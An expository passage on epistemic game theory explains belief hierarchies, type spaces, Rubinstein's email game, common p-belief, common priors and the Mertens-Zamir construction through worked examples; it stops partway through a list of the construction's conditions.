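# Belief hierarchies as sets: how beliefs about beliefs are built into type spaces

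## Sets, events and orders of belief

In game theory, a belief hierarchy is the infinite list of one player's beliefs about the facts of a situation, about what the other players believe about those facts, about what they believe about one another's beliefs, and so on. These lists matter when people choose under uncertainty and each person's result depends on what the others do. A bidder in an auction, for example, cares both what the object is worth and what her rivals think it is worth, because their bids depend on their opinions of its value and on what they think her opinion is. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a compact substitute for the list, called a type, which represents all of a player's beliefs with a single probability distribution. Game theorists have used types ever since, and much of the theory of interactive belief concerns exactly how types relate to hierarchies.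 The theory is expressed in terms of sets. A belief assigns probabilities to subsets of some space, and a belief about a belief does the same on a space whose points are themselves beliefs.

In a simple example, Ann and Bob run rival firms, and each must decide whether to enter a new market. The only basic fact they don't know is whether demand will be high or low. We write 1 for high demand and 0 for low. Each value is a *state of nature*, a full description of the basic facts, and the set of states is S = {0, 1}.

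### From a number to a measure on pairs

Ann's first-order belief is her belief about S. It consists of a probability for 1 and a probability for 0, which add up to one, so a single number determines both. If she thinks high demand is 70 per cent likely, her first-order belief is 0.7. Her possible first-order beliefs therefore form the interval [0, 1].

Ann's second-order belief also covers Bob's first-order belief, a number in [0, 1] that she doesn't know. She is therefore uncertain about a pair (s, q), where s is the state of nature and q is the probability Bob assigns to s = 1. The set of all such pairs is the *product space* {0, 1} × [0, 1]. It can be drawn as two parallel line segments, one for low demand and one for high, where each point on a segment is a possible value of q. Ann's second-order belief is a probability measure on this set, which distributes a total probability of one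 over the two segments.

Two separate beliefs, one about demand and one about Bob's number, would leave out how Ann thinks the two are related. Suppose she thinks high and low demand are equally likely, and that Bob's number is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. She may put half her weight on (1, 0.9) and half on (0, 0.1), in which case she takes Bob to be well informed. Or she may put half on (1, 0.1) and half on (0, 0.9), in which case she expects him to consider the wrong level of demand more likely. If Bob enters only when he thinks high demand likely, Ann expects a competitor exactly when demand is high in the first case, and expects to have the high-demand market to herself in the second. Her best decision may therefore differ between the two cases, even though her separate beliefs about demand and Bob's number are the same.

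Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, illustrate the point with a game in which two players try to coordinate on heads or tails. The unknown fact for each player is the other's choice. An analyst learns that player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to be sure that player 1 will choose heads or sure that player 1 will choose tails. The analyst still cannot tell whether player 1 thinks player 2 is rational, because player 1 may believe that player 2 chooses heads exactly when expecting tails. Player 2's rationality depends on whether the choice fits the belief, so the analyst needs player 1's joint probability measure over player 2's choices and beliefs.

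### Which subsets count as events

Listing the probability of each point is enough to describe a probability measure on S, but not on [0, 1], where a measure can give every point probability zero and still give positive probability to intervals. We therefore assign probabilities to subsets, though in general we cannot assign them to all subsets. Under the usual axioms of set theory, for example, length cannot be extended to every subset of [0, 1] while keeping its basic properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that even a finite set of basic facts has uncountably many probability measures on it, so the choice of subsets needs care from the second order of belief on.

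The modeller therefore chooses which subsets will have probabilities. A *sigma-algebra* on a set X is a collection of subsets that contains X, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any finite or countably infinite list of its members. Its members are called *events*. The natural sigma-algebra on S has four events: the empty set, {0}, {1} and S. The usual choice on [0, 1] is the smallest sigma-algebra that contains every interval.

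A *probability measure* on X assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, and assigns 1 to X itself. It is also countably additive, which means that the probabilities of finitely or countably many non-overlapping events add up to the probability of their union. Δ(X) denotes the set of all probability measures on the events of X. In the example, Δ(S) is [0, 1], and Ann's second-order belief is a member of Δ(S × Δ(S)).

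That last expression requires events in Δ(S), that is, sets of beliefs. Take the statement "Bob gives high demand at least 0.6". It is true of some beliefs that Bob might hold and false of others, and those of which it is true make up the interval [0.6, 1]. A statement about Bob's belief is thus a subset of the space of his beliefs, and Ann can assign that subset a probability just as she assigns one to {1}. For a general space X, an event E in it and a level p, the corresponding set is

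{μ ∈ Δ(X) : μ(E) ≥ p},

the set of all measures that give E at least p. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, take these as generating sets: the events of Δ(X) are the members of the smallest sigma-algebra that contains every one of them. Other statements about beliefs then come for free. "More than 0.6" is the union of "at least 0.6 + 1/n" over all whole numbers n, and "exactly 0.6" is what remains of "at least 0.6" after removing it.

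If too few events are available to a player, the player can lack higher-order beliefs. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) contains an example in which player 1 gives a certain state of nature probability ½. But the set of cases in which that state obtains and player 2 gives it positive probability is not an event available to player 1, so player 1 has a first-order belief but no second-order belief.

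### Marginals, coherence and cylinder sets

The events of a product space form the smallest sigma-algebra that contains every rectangle whose sides are both events. For example, "demand is high and Bob gives high demand probability at least 0.6" is the rectangle {1} × [0.6, 1]. The *projection* onto S sends the pair (s, q) to s. The *marginal* of Ann's second-order belief on S is the belief about S that this projection induces, so it gives {1} the probability that her joint measure gives {1} × [0, 1]. Different joint measures can have the same marginals, as in the two versions of the example above, where Ann's marginal on S is half and half and her marginal on Bob's number is half on 0.9 and half on 0.1.

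The marginal of a second-order belief on S is itself a belief about S, and it should equal the first-order belief. If Ann's first-order belief gave high demand probability 0.5 while her second-order belief put weight 0.7 on the high-demand segment, she would have two probabilities for one event. *Coherence* rules out such conflicts at every order. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, defends it by asking which of several first-order beliefs one should use to check whether a player is rational.

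The higher orders repeat the construction. Put X₀ = S and X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), and in general

Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁).

A belief of order k is a member of Δ(Xₖ₋₁). For example, Ann's third-order belief is a measure on triples consisting of a state of nature, Bob's first-order belief, and Bob's second-order belief. A belief hierarchy is a sequence μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … with one belief for each order. It is coherent if the marginal of μₖ on Xₖ₋₂ is μₖ₋₁ for every k ≥ 2.

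Describing Bob's beliefs at all orders requires an infinite product, S × Δ(X₀) × Δ(X₁) × …, in which a point consists of a state of nature and a belief of Bob's at every order. A *cylinder set* is a subset of such a product defined by a condition on finitely many coordinates. An example is "Demand is high and Bob's first-order belief is at least 0.6, whatever his higher-order beliefs." Two probability measures that agree on all cylinder sets agree on every event of the product. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) uses this fact to show that no two measures on the infinite product can yield the same hierarchy, and *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) notes that the values on cylinder sets determine a type's measure. A hierarchy therefore corresponds to at most one measure on the product, but it is harder to establish whether such a measure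 exists.

### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi wanted to get rid of belief hierarchies in the study of games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed an apparent infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory of these games. Player 1's choice depends on what he expects player 2's payoffs to be. It also depends on what he expects player 2 to expect about player 1's payoffs, then on what he thinks player 2 thinks player 1 thinks about player 2's payoffs, and so on. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order expectations, so in a five-player game each has four and sixteen. Harsanyi described each order as a distribution over only the other player's distributions of the order below. Later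 writers replaced this with the joint measures described above, for the reason that Dekel and Siniscalchi give. Harsanyi granted that a mathematician could make such a hierarchy rigorous, but thought that any model based on it would remain "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

His solution uses an example of two competing firms that do not know each other's costs and finances. He supposes that before the firms act, chance determines each firm's costs and resources and how much it learns about the other. Each firm then has a list of attributes, some describing its payoffs and others its beliefs. Each firm sees only its own list, but both know the joint distribution from which chance drew the two lists. The possible values of a player's list are the player's *types*. This stops the regress because each of the rival's types includes beliefs. A firm that has probabilities for the rival's types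 therefore also has probabilities for the rival's beliefs, including those about the firm's own beliefs, and no one has to specify these separately.

In most of the paper, Harsanyi assumed that all the types' beliefs derive from one distribution that everybody knows. The general definition drops this assumption. A *type space* on S consists of a set of types for each player, with a collection of events on that set, and a map that assigns each type a probability measure over S and the other players' types. The map must be measurable, which means that for every event E and every number p between 0 and 1, the types that assign E probability at least p form an event.

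The following type space has two types for Ann, a and a′, and two for Bob, b and b′. The numbers come from an example of Siniscalchi's, with the uncertain fact relabelled as high or low demand. The second column is the type space, and the other two follow from it. Each pair in the last column gives a state of nature and the other player's probability for high demand.

| Type | Measure over S and the other's types | First-order belief (probability of 1) | Second-order belief |
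|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, a | (1, b) with 1 | 1 | (1, 0.5) with 1 |
| Ann, a′ | (1, b′) with 0.3; (0, b′) with 0.7 | 0.3 | (1, 0) with 0.3; (0, 0) with 0.7 |
| Bob, b | (1, a′) with 0.5; (0, a) with 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0.3) with 0.5; (0, 1) with 0.5 |
| Bob, b′ | (0, a′) with 1 | 0 | (0, 0.3) with 1 |

Unfolding a type starts with its first-order belief, which is its marginal on S. For Bob of type b, this is a probability of 0.5 on high demand. His second-order belief comes from replacing each of Ann's types in his measure with that type's first-order belief, while keeping the weights the same. He gives 0.5 to "high demand, and Ann is of type a′", and type a′ gives high demand 0.3, so this becomes the pair (1, 0.3). He gives the other 0.5 to "low demand, and Ann is of type a", and type a is certain of high demand, so this becomes (0, 1). Bob therefore thinks that Ann favors the wrong demand level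 whichever one is true, which his two marginals alone would not show.

To get third-order beliefs, we replace each type's label with its first- and second-order beliefs together. Ann of type a is then certain that demand is high, that Bob considers high and low demand equally likely, and that Bob assigns probability 0.5 to the event that she assigns probability 0.7 to low demand.

Heifetz and Samet state the rule for every order at once. Each combination of a state of nature and other players' types has an unfolded description up to order k. A type's belief of order k + 1 gives an event E the same probability that the type's own measure gives to the set of combinations whose description lies in E. A hierarchy built this way is always coherent, because all its orders are marginals of the same measure. The other player's types have coherent hierarchies for the same reason, so each player is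 also certain that the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel used this condition, called common certainty of coherence, to build type spaces.

### The belief operator

A state of nature together with a type for each player is a *state of the world*. The example has eight of them, since there are two states of nature, two types of Ann and two of Bob. At each state every player has a probability measure, the one that belongs to his or her type there, and the standard convention makes players certain of their own types. For an event E and a level p, the *belief operator* of player i picks out the set

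Bᵢᵖ(E) = the states of the world at which player i gives E probability at least p.

The operator's output is also an event, so another player can have a belief about it, and one can apply the operator repeatedly. For example, if E is the event "demand is high", Bob gives E probability at least 0.5 at exactly the four states where he is of type b. Those four states form a new event. Ann gives this new event probability at least 0.6 at exactly the four states where she is of type a, because type a is certain that Bob is of type b and type a′ is certain that he is not. The statement "Ann gives probability at least 0.6 to Bob's giving probability at least 0.5 to high demand" therefore corresponds to a set of four states. Statements of any depth correspond to sets in the same way.

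The operator is *monotone*, meaning that if E lies inside F, then Bᵢᵖ(E) lies inside Bᵢᵖ(F). Anyone who assigns probability at least p to "demand is high and Bob is of type b" must also assign at least p to "demand is high", since a set is never less probable than its subsets. In *Common p-Belief*, Kajii and Morris (1997) prove the property for models with uncountably many possible signals, where conditional probabilities are unique only up to events of probability zero. They credit the finite and countable versions to Monderer and Samet.

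A player can believe each of two events to some degree without believing to the same degree that both hold. Bob of type b gives probability 0.5 to "demand is high" and 0.5 to "Ann is of type a", but 0 to both holding together. This cannot happen when the probabilities are 1, because a player who is certain of E and certain of F is certain that both hold. Dekel and Siniscalchi rely on that property when they build up common belief in rationality order by order.

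### Explicit and implicit descriptions

Heifetz and Samet call a hierarchy an *explicit* description of a player's beliefs and a type an *implicit* one. An explicit description starts only from S, so the modeller knows all the candidate descriptions in advance. But it is an infinite sequence of measures on larger and larger spaces, and a player who wants to compare expected payoffs needs a single measure to average over. Ann can use her hierarchy for this only if someone first shows that it amounts to a single probability measure on some space. Even when it does, the result is unwieldy. *Data as Commodity* (2025), which applies the theory to the pricing of information, calls the universal belief space of Mertens and Zamir, a space meant to contain every state of the world, "useless for computation", though it accepts it as the right general answer.

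A type has a single measure from the start, but it has meaning only within its own type space. In the example above, Ann's probability for high demand is either 1 or 0.3. It is not 0.6 at any state, so Bob cannot assign positive probability to its being 0.6, and Ann cannot suppose that he does. The modeller may have wanted only a simple example, but this restriction is a strong assumption, and both players are certain of it at every order. A larger type space removes it but may well bring others. A type space can also contain types that differ only in their labels. If Bob had a third type with exactly the same measure as b, it would have exactly the same hierarchy as b. Dekel and Siniscalchi call such types redundant. They regard hierarchies as the real objects and types as a device for representing them, so for them two redundant types do not differ in belief.

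Getting from types to hierarchies is easy, and *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) also describes this extraction of an explicit description from an implicit one. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* raises two questions about the converse: whether every combination of hierarchies, one for each player, arises at some state of some type space, and, if so, whether a single type space generates them all. If both answers are yes, hierarchies and types describe the same beliefs, apart from redundant labels. The answers depend on the modeller's *specification*, meaning the choice of basic states, of the subsets that count as events, and of the restrictions on beliefs at each order.

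## The email game: how each order of belief rules out types

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players exchange automatic emails about a fact that only one of them has observed. Each email that arrives makes both players certain of the fact at one more order of belief. The type space is infinite but simple enough that we can work out by hand exactly which types satisfy a statement about higher-order beliefs, and how much the players' choices depend on orders that a modeller might ignore.

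### Messages and types

Ann and Bob must each decide whether to attack. The state of nature is either θ₁, in which an attack benefits them if both take part, or θ₀, in which it never does. The prior probability of θ₀ is 0.1. Only Ann observes the state, and if it is θ₁, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message fails to arrive with probability 0.1, and the exchange stops at the first failure.

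Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and this number is the player's type, t₁ for Ann and t₂ for Bob. If Ann's type is 0, the state is θ₀. If it is 3, the state is θ₁, and either her third message got lost, in which case Bob's type is 2, or his reply to it did, in which case his type is 3. The possible pairs (t₁, t₂) therefore form a single line:

(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), …

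The pairs have prior probabilities 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before. Every type except Ann's type 0 considers two neighbouring pairs possible, and assigns probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526, to the earlier pair and about 0.474 to the later one.

| Type | Measure over the state and the other's type |
|---|---|
| Ann, 0 | (θ₀, 0) with 1 |
| Ann, k ≥ 1 | (θ₁, k − 1) with 0.526; (θ₁, k) with 0.474 |
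| Bob, 0 | (θ₀, 0) with 0.526; (θ₁, 1) with 0.474 |
| Bob, k ≥ 1 | (θ₁, k) with 0.526; (θ₁, k + 1) with 0.474 |

### Certainty, order by order

Let E be the event "the state is θ₁", which contains every pair from (1, 0) onwards. Ann and Bob are each certain of E if their own type is at least 1. At type 0, Bob is not certain of E because he gives θ₀ more than half the probability. So both are certain of E when t₁ ≥ 1 and t₂ ≥ 1.

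We now apply the certainty operator again, to the set we just found. Ann of type 1 thinks that Bob may well be of type 0, so she is not certain that both are certain of E, and her type drops out. Bob of type 1 is certain that Ann's type is 1 or 2, and both of those types are certain of E, so his type stays in. It drops out at the third order, because he gives probability 0.526 to Ann's type 1, which dropped out at the second.

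| Order | Types at which both are certain | Type removed | Prior probability of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| E itself | t₁ ≥ 1 | Ann, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | t₁ ≥ 1, t₂ ≥ 1 | Bob, 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | t₁ ≥ 2, t₂ ≥ 1 | Ann, 1 | 0.729 |
| 3 | t₁ ≥ 2, t₂ ≥ 2 | Bob, 1 | 0.656 |
| 4 | t₁ ≥ 3, t₂ ≥ 2 | Ann, 2 | 0.590 |

Each further order removes the first remaining type, alternating between Bob's and Ann's, and the set at order n consists of the cases in which at least n messages arrived. Morris (1999) derives the same sequence of sets on a line of states in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. If both players are of type 50, for example, 99 messages have arrived, and certainty holds at 99 orders but fails at the hundredth. Every set in the sequence has positive probability, but no pair of types belongs to all of them, so E is never commonly certain.

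Unfolding the types into hierarchies shows the order at which they differ. Ann's types 1 and 2 have the same first-order belief, since both are certain of θ₁. They differ at the second order, where type 2 is certain that Bob is certain of θ₁ and type 1 is not. Types 2 and 3 have the same beliefs up to the third order and differ at the fourth. In general, Ann's types k and k + 1 agree up to order 2k − 1. As k grows, the hierarchies converge, order by order, to the hierarchy of a player for whom θ₁ is commonly certain. No type in this space has that limiting hierarchy, which belongs to a type space with one state and one type for each player.

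### Why nobody attacks

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give the game the following payoffs.

| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in θ₁ | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Attack in θ₀ | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Hold back in either state | 0 | 0 |

In θ₁ it pays to attack only if the other player attacks with probability at least 0.6. If θ₁ were commonly certain, the game would have an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which both hold back. (In an equilibrium, each player's action is best given what the others do.)

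In the email game, only holding back survives, however many messages arrive. Ann of type 0 knows that the state is θ₀, where attacking gives a negative payoff whatever Bob does, so she holds back. Bob of type 0 gives probability 0.526 to facing that type of Ann, in which case he would lose 1.4 by attacking. He gets at most 0.4 otherwise, so his expected payoff from attacking is at best about −0.55, and he holds back. Ann of type 1 knows that the state is θ₁, but she gives probability 0.526 to Bob's being of type 0 and holding back. Her expected payoff from attacking is at most 0.474 × 0.4 − 0.526 × 0.6, or about −0.13, so she holds back too. The same reasoning applies to Bob of type 1, who may be facing Ann of type 1, then to Ann of type 2, who may be facing Bob of type 1, and so on through all the types.

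A more reliable network doesn't help. If messages fail with probability ε, each type from 1 upwards assigns the earlier pair a probability of 1/(2 − ε), which is more than one half for every positive ε. The other player therefore attacks with probability below one half, which is less than the required 0.6. The induction also requires Bob to hold back when he hears nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, the state without messages has a prior probability of 0.51, so a player who hears nothing considers that state more likely at any failure rate. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic, and also when there are more than two players, provided that they never all meet at once.

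The players could coordinate if they communicated less. Suppose that neither learns anything. Each gives θ₁ probability 0.9, so if both attack, each expects 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. Holding back yields 0, so both attacking is an equilibrium. Now suppose that Ann's computer sends its one message and Bob's never replies. In θ₁, Ann is 90 per cent sure that the message arrived. If Bob attacks whenever he receives it, she expects 0.30 from attacking, and Bob, having received it, knows that she will attack. The confirmations prevent coordination, even though each one that arrives adds an order of certainty.

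### From certainty to probability p

In the one-message version, the players can coordinate without common certainty, since Ann is never certain that Bob knows. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker condition that this version satisfies, called *common p-belief*. An event is common p-belief if both players give it probability at least p, both give probability at least p to the event that they both do so, and so on at every order. The definition keeps the infinite sequence of sets but replaces certainty with the belief operator at level p.

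An event F is *p-evident* if both players give F probability at least p whenever F is true. Common p-belief can be checked with such events, without computing that sequence set by set, because E is common p-belief at a state exactly when the state lies in some p-evident event F throughout which both players give E probability at least p. If such an F exists, both players p-believe E and F throughout F, so by monotonicity F lies inside each successive set in the sequence. For the converse, Oyama's (2015) lecture slides, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, take the intersection of all the sets as F. By countable additivity, a player who gives every set in a shrinking sequence probability at least p also gives their intersection probability at least p, so the intersection is p-evident.

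In the one-message version, let F be the event that Ann's message was sent and arrived. When F is true, Ann assigns it probability 0.9 and Bob is certain of it, so F is 0.9-evident and θ₁ is common 0.9-belief. In the full email game, lowering the required probability from 1 to 0.9, or even to 0.5, changes nothing, because a type drops out of the sequence when it assigns probability only 0.474 to the set that remains. For p at or below 0.474, E is p-evident and therefore common p-belief whenever it is true. Morris quotes a general bound for p below one half. Under a common prior, if an event of prior probability P combines one condition on each player's information, it is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − (1 − P)(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). This guarantees 0.7 for P = 0.9 and p = 0.4, but the guarantee disappears as p approaches one half.

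Payoffs determine which p matters. Oyama analyses a game in which acting with the other player yields 1 − p and acting alone yields −p, unless the player's own type makes acting a bad choice whatever the other does. A type can act in equilibrium exactly when the favourable event is common p-belief at that type. The payoffs in θ₁ above fit this form with p = 0.6. If we change them so that a joint attack yields 0.6 and a lone attack yields −0.4, p falls to 0.4. The email game then has an equilibrium in which every type from 1 upwards attacks, with Ann's type 1 expecting a payoff of about 0.07. So Rubinstein's result depends both on the messages and on the joint attack being the riskier of the two equilibria.

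Monderer and Samet's theorem covers games in general. It starts with an equilibrium of the game with commonly known payoffs in which each player would strictly lose by deviating. If, with prior probability close to 1, those payoffs are common p-belief for a p close to 1, then the game with uncertainty has an equilibrium in which the players act as they do in the original equilibrium with probability close to 1. Oyama notes that the theorem doesn't require the players to share a prior. In the email game, setting the prior probability of θ₀ and the failure probability to the same small number makes θ₁ as probable as one likes. But θ₁ has no chance of being common p-belief for p above one half, so the theorem doesn't show that there is an equilibrium in which the players attack.

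The same fragility arises without email. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two players each read a number on a circle, and their readings differ by at most ε. If ε is zero, every event is common p-belief whenever it is true. But if an event excludes a small neighbourhood of some pair of equal readings, then for any p above one half, it is never common p-belief when ε is positive but small enough.

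The word "both" in the definition also matters. Morris compares common p-belief with *iterated* p-belief, in which Ann p-believes E, p-believes that Bob p-believes E, p-believes that Bob p-believes that she p-believes E, and so on, and likewise for Bob. The two conditions coincide at p = 1 but not below it, because a player may give each of two events probability p without giving p to both together. In his example with six equally likely states, E is iterated 0.6-belief at one state and common 0.6-belief at none. He also constructs cases, for levels above one half, in which an event is almost always iterated p-belief but never common p-belief. Common p-belief is the condition relevant to equilibrium, while he shows that iterated p-belief is the one for studying players who repeatedly adjust their choices to each other's.

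### What a common prior implies at finite orders

In the email game both players' beliefs come from one prior distribution, which each updates on private information. Economists usually assume such a *common prior*. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that this assumption places almost no restriction on the lower orders of belief. The only requirement is common knowledge that every player gives probability zero to the combination of an event being true and another player giving it probability zero. For example, Ann cannot be certain both that demand is low and that Bob gives low demand probability zero. Lipman calls this condition *weak consistency*, and it amounts to the players' priors having the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same states. For any finite model that satisfies it, and any number N, there is another finite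 model with a common prior and a state at which all beliefs up to order N match those in the original model.

His example begins with a plain difference of opinion. There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and neither player has any information. Player 1 gives s₁ probability 2/3 and player 2 gives it 1/3, and both facts are commonly known. To match these beliefs up to the second order, make four copies of each state and let all eight copies be equally likely. Player 1 learns which of these sets contains the true copy:

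- copies 1 and 2 of s₁ with copy 1 of s₂
- copies 3 and 4 of s₁ with copy 2 of s₂
- copies 3 and 4 of s₂

In the first two sets, player 1 gives s₁ probability 2/3, as in the original model. Player 2's sets are the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged, so in the first two, player 2 gives s₁ probability 1/3.

Suppose the true copy is the first copy of either state. Player 1 then considers only player 2's first two sets possible. Player 2 gives s₁ probability 1/3 in both, so the second-order beliefs match the original. The third-order beliefs differ, because player 1 thinks that player 2 may be in the second set, where player 2 thinks that player 1 may have learned that the state is s₂. As in the email game, the exceptional case is at the end of a chain of overlapping information sets, and a longer chain moves it to a higher order. Each further order doubles the number of copies. An infinite chain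 of this kind would need a uniform distribution over infinitely many copies, which countable additivity rules out. In any case, Mertens and Zamir had shown that a complete hierarchy determines whether the beliefs are consistent with a common prior.

Lipman also applies the example to trade. Suppose player 1 owns an asset worth 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. Player 1 values it at 4/3 on average and player 2 at 5/3, so both would gain from a sale at 3/2. By a well-known theorem, such gains from trade can never be common knowledge between risk-neutral players with a common prior. In the model with copies, both players know that there are gains from trade, know that both know this, and so on up to order N, but not at order N + 1. A difference in information can therefore produce the same beliefs, up to any finite order, as a disagreement in priors that is common knowledge.

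Mertens and Zamir proved that finite models come arbitrarily close to every hierarchy, if closeness means nearly equal beliefs up to a high order. Lipman combined this result with his own theorem to show that common-prior models also come arbitrarily close to every hierarchy. For models with infinitely many states, he needs a further condition, which stops the players' probabilities from shrinking at different rates far out along the list of states. In the first draft, *Approximately Common Priors* (1995), Lipman found support in these results for both sides of the long dispute about common priors. Anyone who cares about only finitely many orders of belief loses very little by assuming a common prior. But the assumption has strong consequences, such as the theorem about trade, and these must come from the infinite hierarchy as a whole, where it is hard to say in plain terms what the assumption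 requires. Players with close beliefs may also behave very differently, as the email game had already shown.

### How high orders select an action

Weinstein and Yildiz generalized that last observation into a theorem about *rationalizable* actions. To find these, we repeatedly delete, for each type, every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions, given the type's own beliefs. The actions that survive are rationalizable, and they are the ones consistent with common belief in rationality. When θ₁ is commonly certain, attacking and holding back are both rationalizable, but in the email game only holding back is.

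The email game can also be made to select attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz replace θ₀ with a state θ₂ in which attacking pays 1.2 if the other player also attacks and 0.2 if not. Ann's type 0 now attacks whatever Bob does, and the induction rules out not attacking for one type after another. With a failure probability of 0.1, it would stop at Ann's type 1, because she would be only 52.6 per cent sure that Bob attacks and she needs to be 60 per cent sure. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore set both the failure probability and the prior probability of θ₂ at one half, so that each type from 1 upwards assigns probability 2/3 to the earlier pair, and every type attacks. A modeller who knows only that θ₁ is certain up to some high order cannot tell which of the two games is being played.

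Simpler chains have the same effect if we drop the common prior. The first type is certain of θ₂ and therefore attacks. The second is certain of θ₁ and certain of facing the first, so it expects the other player to attack and attacks too. The third is certain of θ₁ and certain of facing the second, and so on. The type k steps after the first has the same first k orders of belief as a player for whom θ₁ is commonly certain, but attacking is its only rationalizable action. If the chain starts from a type certain of θ₀ instead, holding back is the only rationalizable action.

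The general proof builds such chains for any game with finitely many actions. Suppose an action is the unique best reply to some belief about the state and the other player's actions. The proof replaces each of the other player's actions in that belief with a type for which it is the only rationalizable choice. The new type then has only one possible belief about what the other player will do, and its belief about the state is unchanged. Each repetition of this step preserves one more order of belief. The result is that for any type in a finite type space, any action rationalizable for it, and any k, there is another type with almost the same first k orders of belief for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one after any sufficiently small further change to the new type's beliefs.

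Economists use *refinements*, which are stricter solution concepts, to choose among several rationalizable outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that if a researcher can observe only finitely many orders of belief, with a little error, a refinement's prediction is safe only if it holds for every rationalizable action, in which case the refinement wasn't needed. They also show that types with a single rationalizable action can be found arbitrarily close to every type. They warn that this doesn't mean types with several rationalizable actions are rare, because the result concerns how close types are to each other, not how probable they are.

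The theorem needs a *richness condition* to start the chains. For every action of every player, there must be a state of nature in which that action is strictly best whatever the others do. The condition fails with only θ₀ and θ₁, because attacking is never strictly best regardless of what the other player does. Holding back is always a best reply to holding back, so no hierarchy over these two states makes attacking the only rationalizable action. The result for attacking therefore depends on adding θ₂ to the basic states, even when both players are certain, to a very high order, that θ₂ is false.

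Penta (2013) objects that richness amounts to dropping every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs. He argues that in many settings this is a needlessly demanding test of a prediction, and he studies what remains when the modeller keeps some of those assumptions. For instance, if the rules of an auction fix how a bid affects the bidder's payment, a modeller may see no reason to allow for a state in which some absurd bid is best whatever the others do. Games with several moves raise a related difficulty, because two plans that differ only after events that never happen give the same payoff, so neither can be strictly best. Weinstein and Yildiz get around this by letting players make occasional mistakes. Their later paper, *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, keeps the payoff structure of an infinitely repeated game common knowledge. It shows that small changes in beliefs can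 still make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable ones, provided they give each player at least what he or she can guarantee alone. This weakens Penta's objection for repeated games, but not for a single auction.

Other disagreements concern which small changes in belief a modeller should allow. The version of the email game that selects attacking gives θ₁ a prior probability of only one half. If the players started from a known prior that made θ₁ nearly certain, this version would be a poor approximation, and Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that nearby models in this stricter sense can select holding back but not attacking. They reply that in many situations the players never started from such a prior and simply have the beliefs they have. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, question the assumption of unlimited reasoning. They argue that several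 rationalizable actions can survive small changes in belief once players allow a slight chance that someone reasons to only a finite depth.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris instead measured closeness by behaviour, counting two types as close only if they act alike in every game. Under their measure, finite type spaces still come arbitrarily close to every hierarchy, but finite type spaces with a common prior do not. Players without a common prior may be willing to bet against each other in ways that common-prior types would not, no matter how many orders of belief the two have in common.

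## Mertens and Zamir's construction: a hierarchy as a sequence of sets

In the email game, we start from a complete type space and unfold its types to find each player's beliefs. A modeller often starts with much less, perhaps assuming only that Ann and Bob each give high demand a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. It isn't obvious that every such assumption can be extended to higher-order beliefs, or that those beliefs fit together into types. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, worked out when a description of finitely many orders can be completed. For each order, they specify the set of all combinations of beliefs the players might have, and they build each set inside a product formed from the set one order below.

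### Sets of possible beliefs

In the first section, Ann's second-order belief was a measure over pairs of a state of nature and Bob's first-order belief. Mertens and Zamir define it over triples (s, q₁, q₂), where s is the state of nature, q₁ is Ann's own probability for high demand and q₂ is Bob's. Including her own belief puts both players' measures on the same space, and a separate condition requires her to be certain of q₁.

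For n players, a *coherent beliefs hierarchy of level K* is a sequence of compact sets C₀, C₁, …, C_K with

C₀ ⊆ S and Cₖ ⊆ Cₖ₋₁ × [Δ(Cₖ₋₁)]ⁿ for k = 1, …, K.

On a line or in a plane, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary, such as the interval [0.6, 0.8] with both endpoints. The general definition preserves what one needs for taking limits. A point of Cₖ consists of a point of Cₖ₋₁ and, for each player, a measure on Cₖ₋₁, which is that player's belief of order k. So a point of C₁ is a state of nature with a first-order belief for each player, and a point of C₂ adds their second-order beliefs. The sets must also satisfy four conditions, of which the second and third apply from k = 2 onwards:

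- Every point of Cₖ₋₁ extends to at least one point of Cₖ. Equivalently, the projection of Cₖ onto Cₖ₋₁ is the whole of Cₖ₋₁.
- At every point of Cₖ, each player's belief of order k has the player's belief of order k − 1 as its marginal on Cₖ₋₂. This is coherence.
- At every point of Cₖ, each player is certain of his or her own belief of order k − 1.
- Take any order-k belief t that a player has somewhere in Cₖ, and collect all the points of Cₖ₋₁ that occur together with t. Then t gives this collection probability 1.

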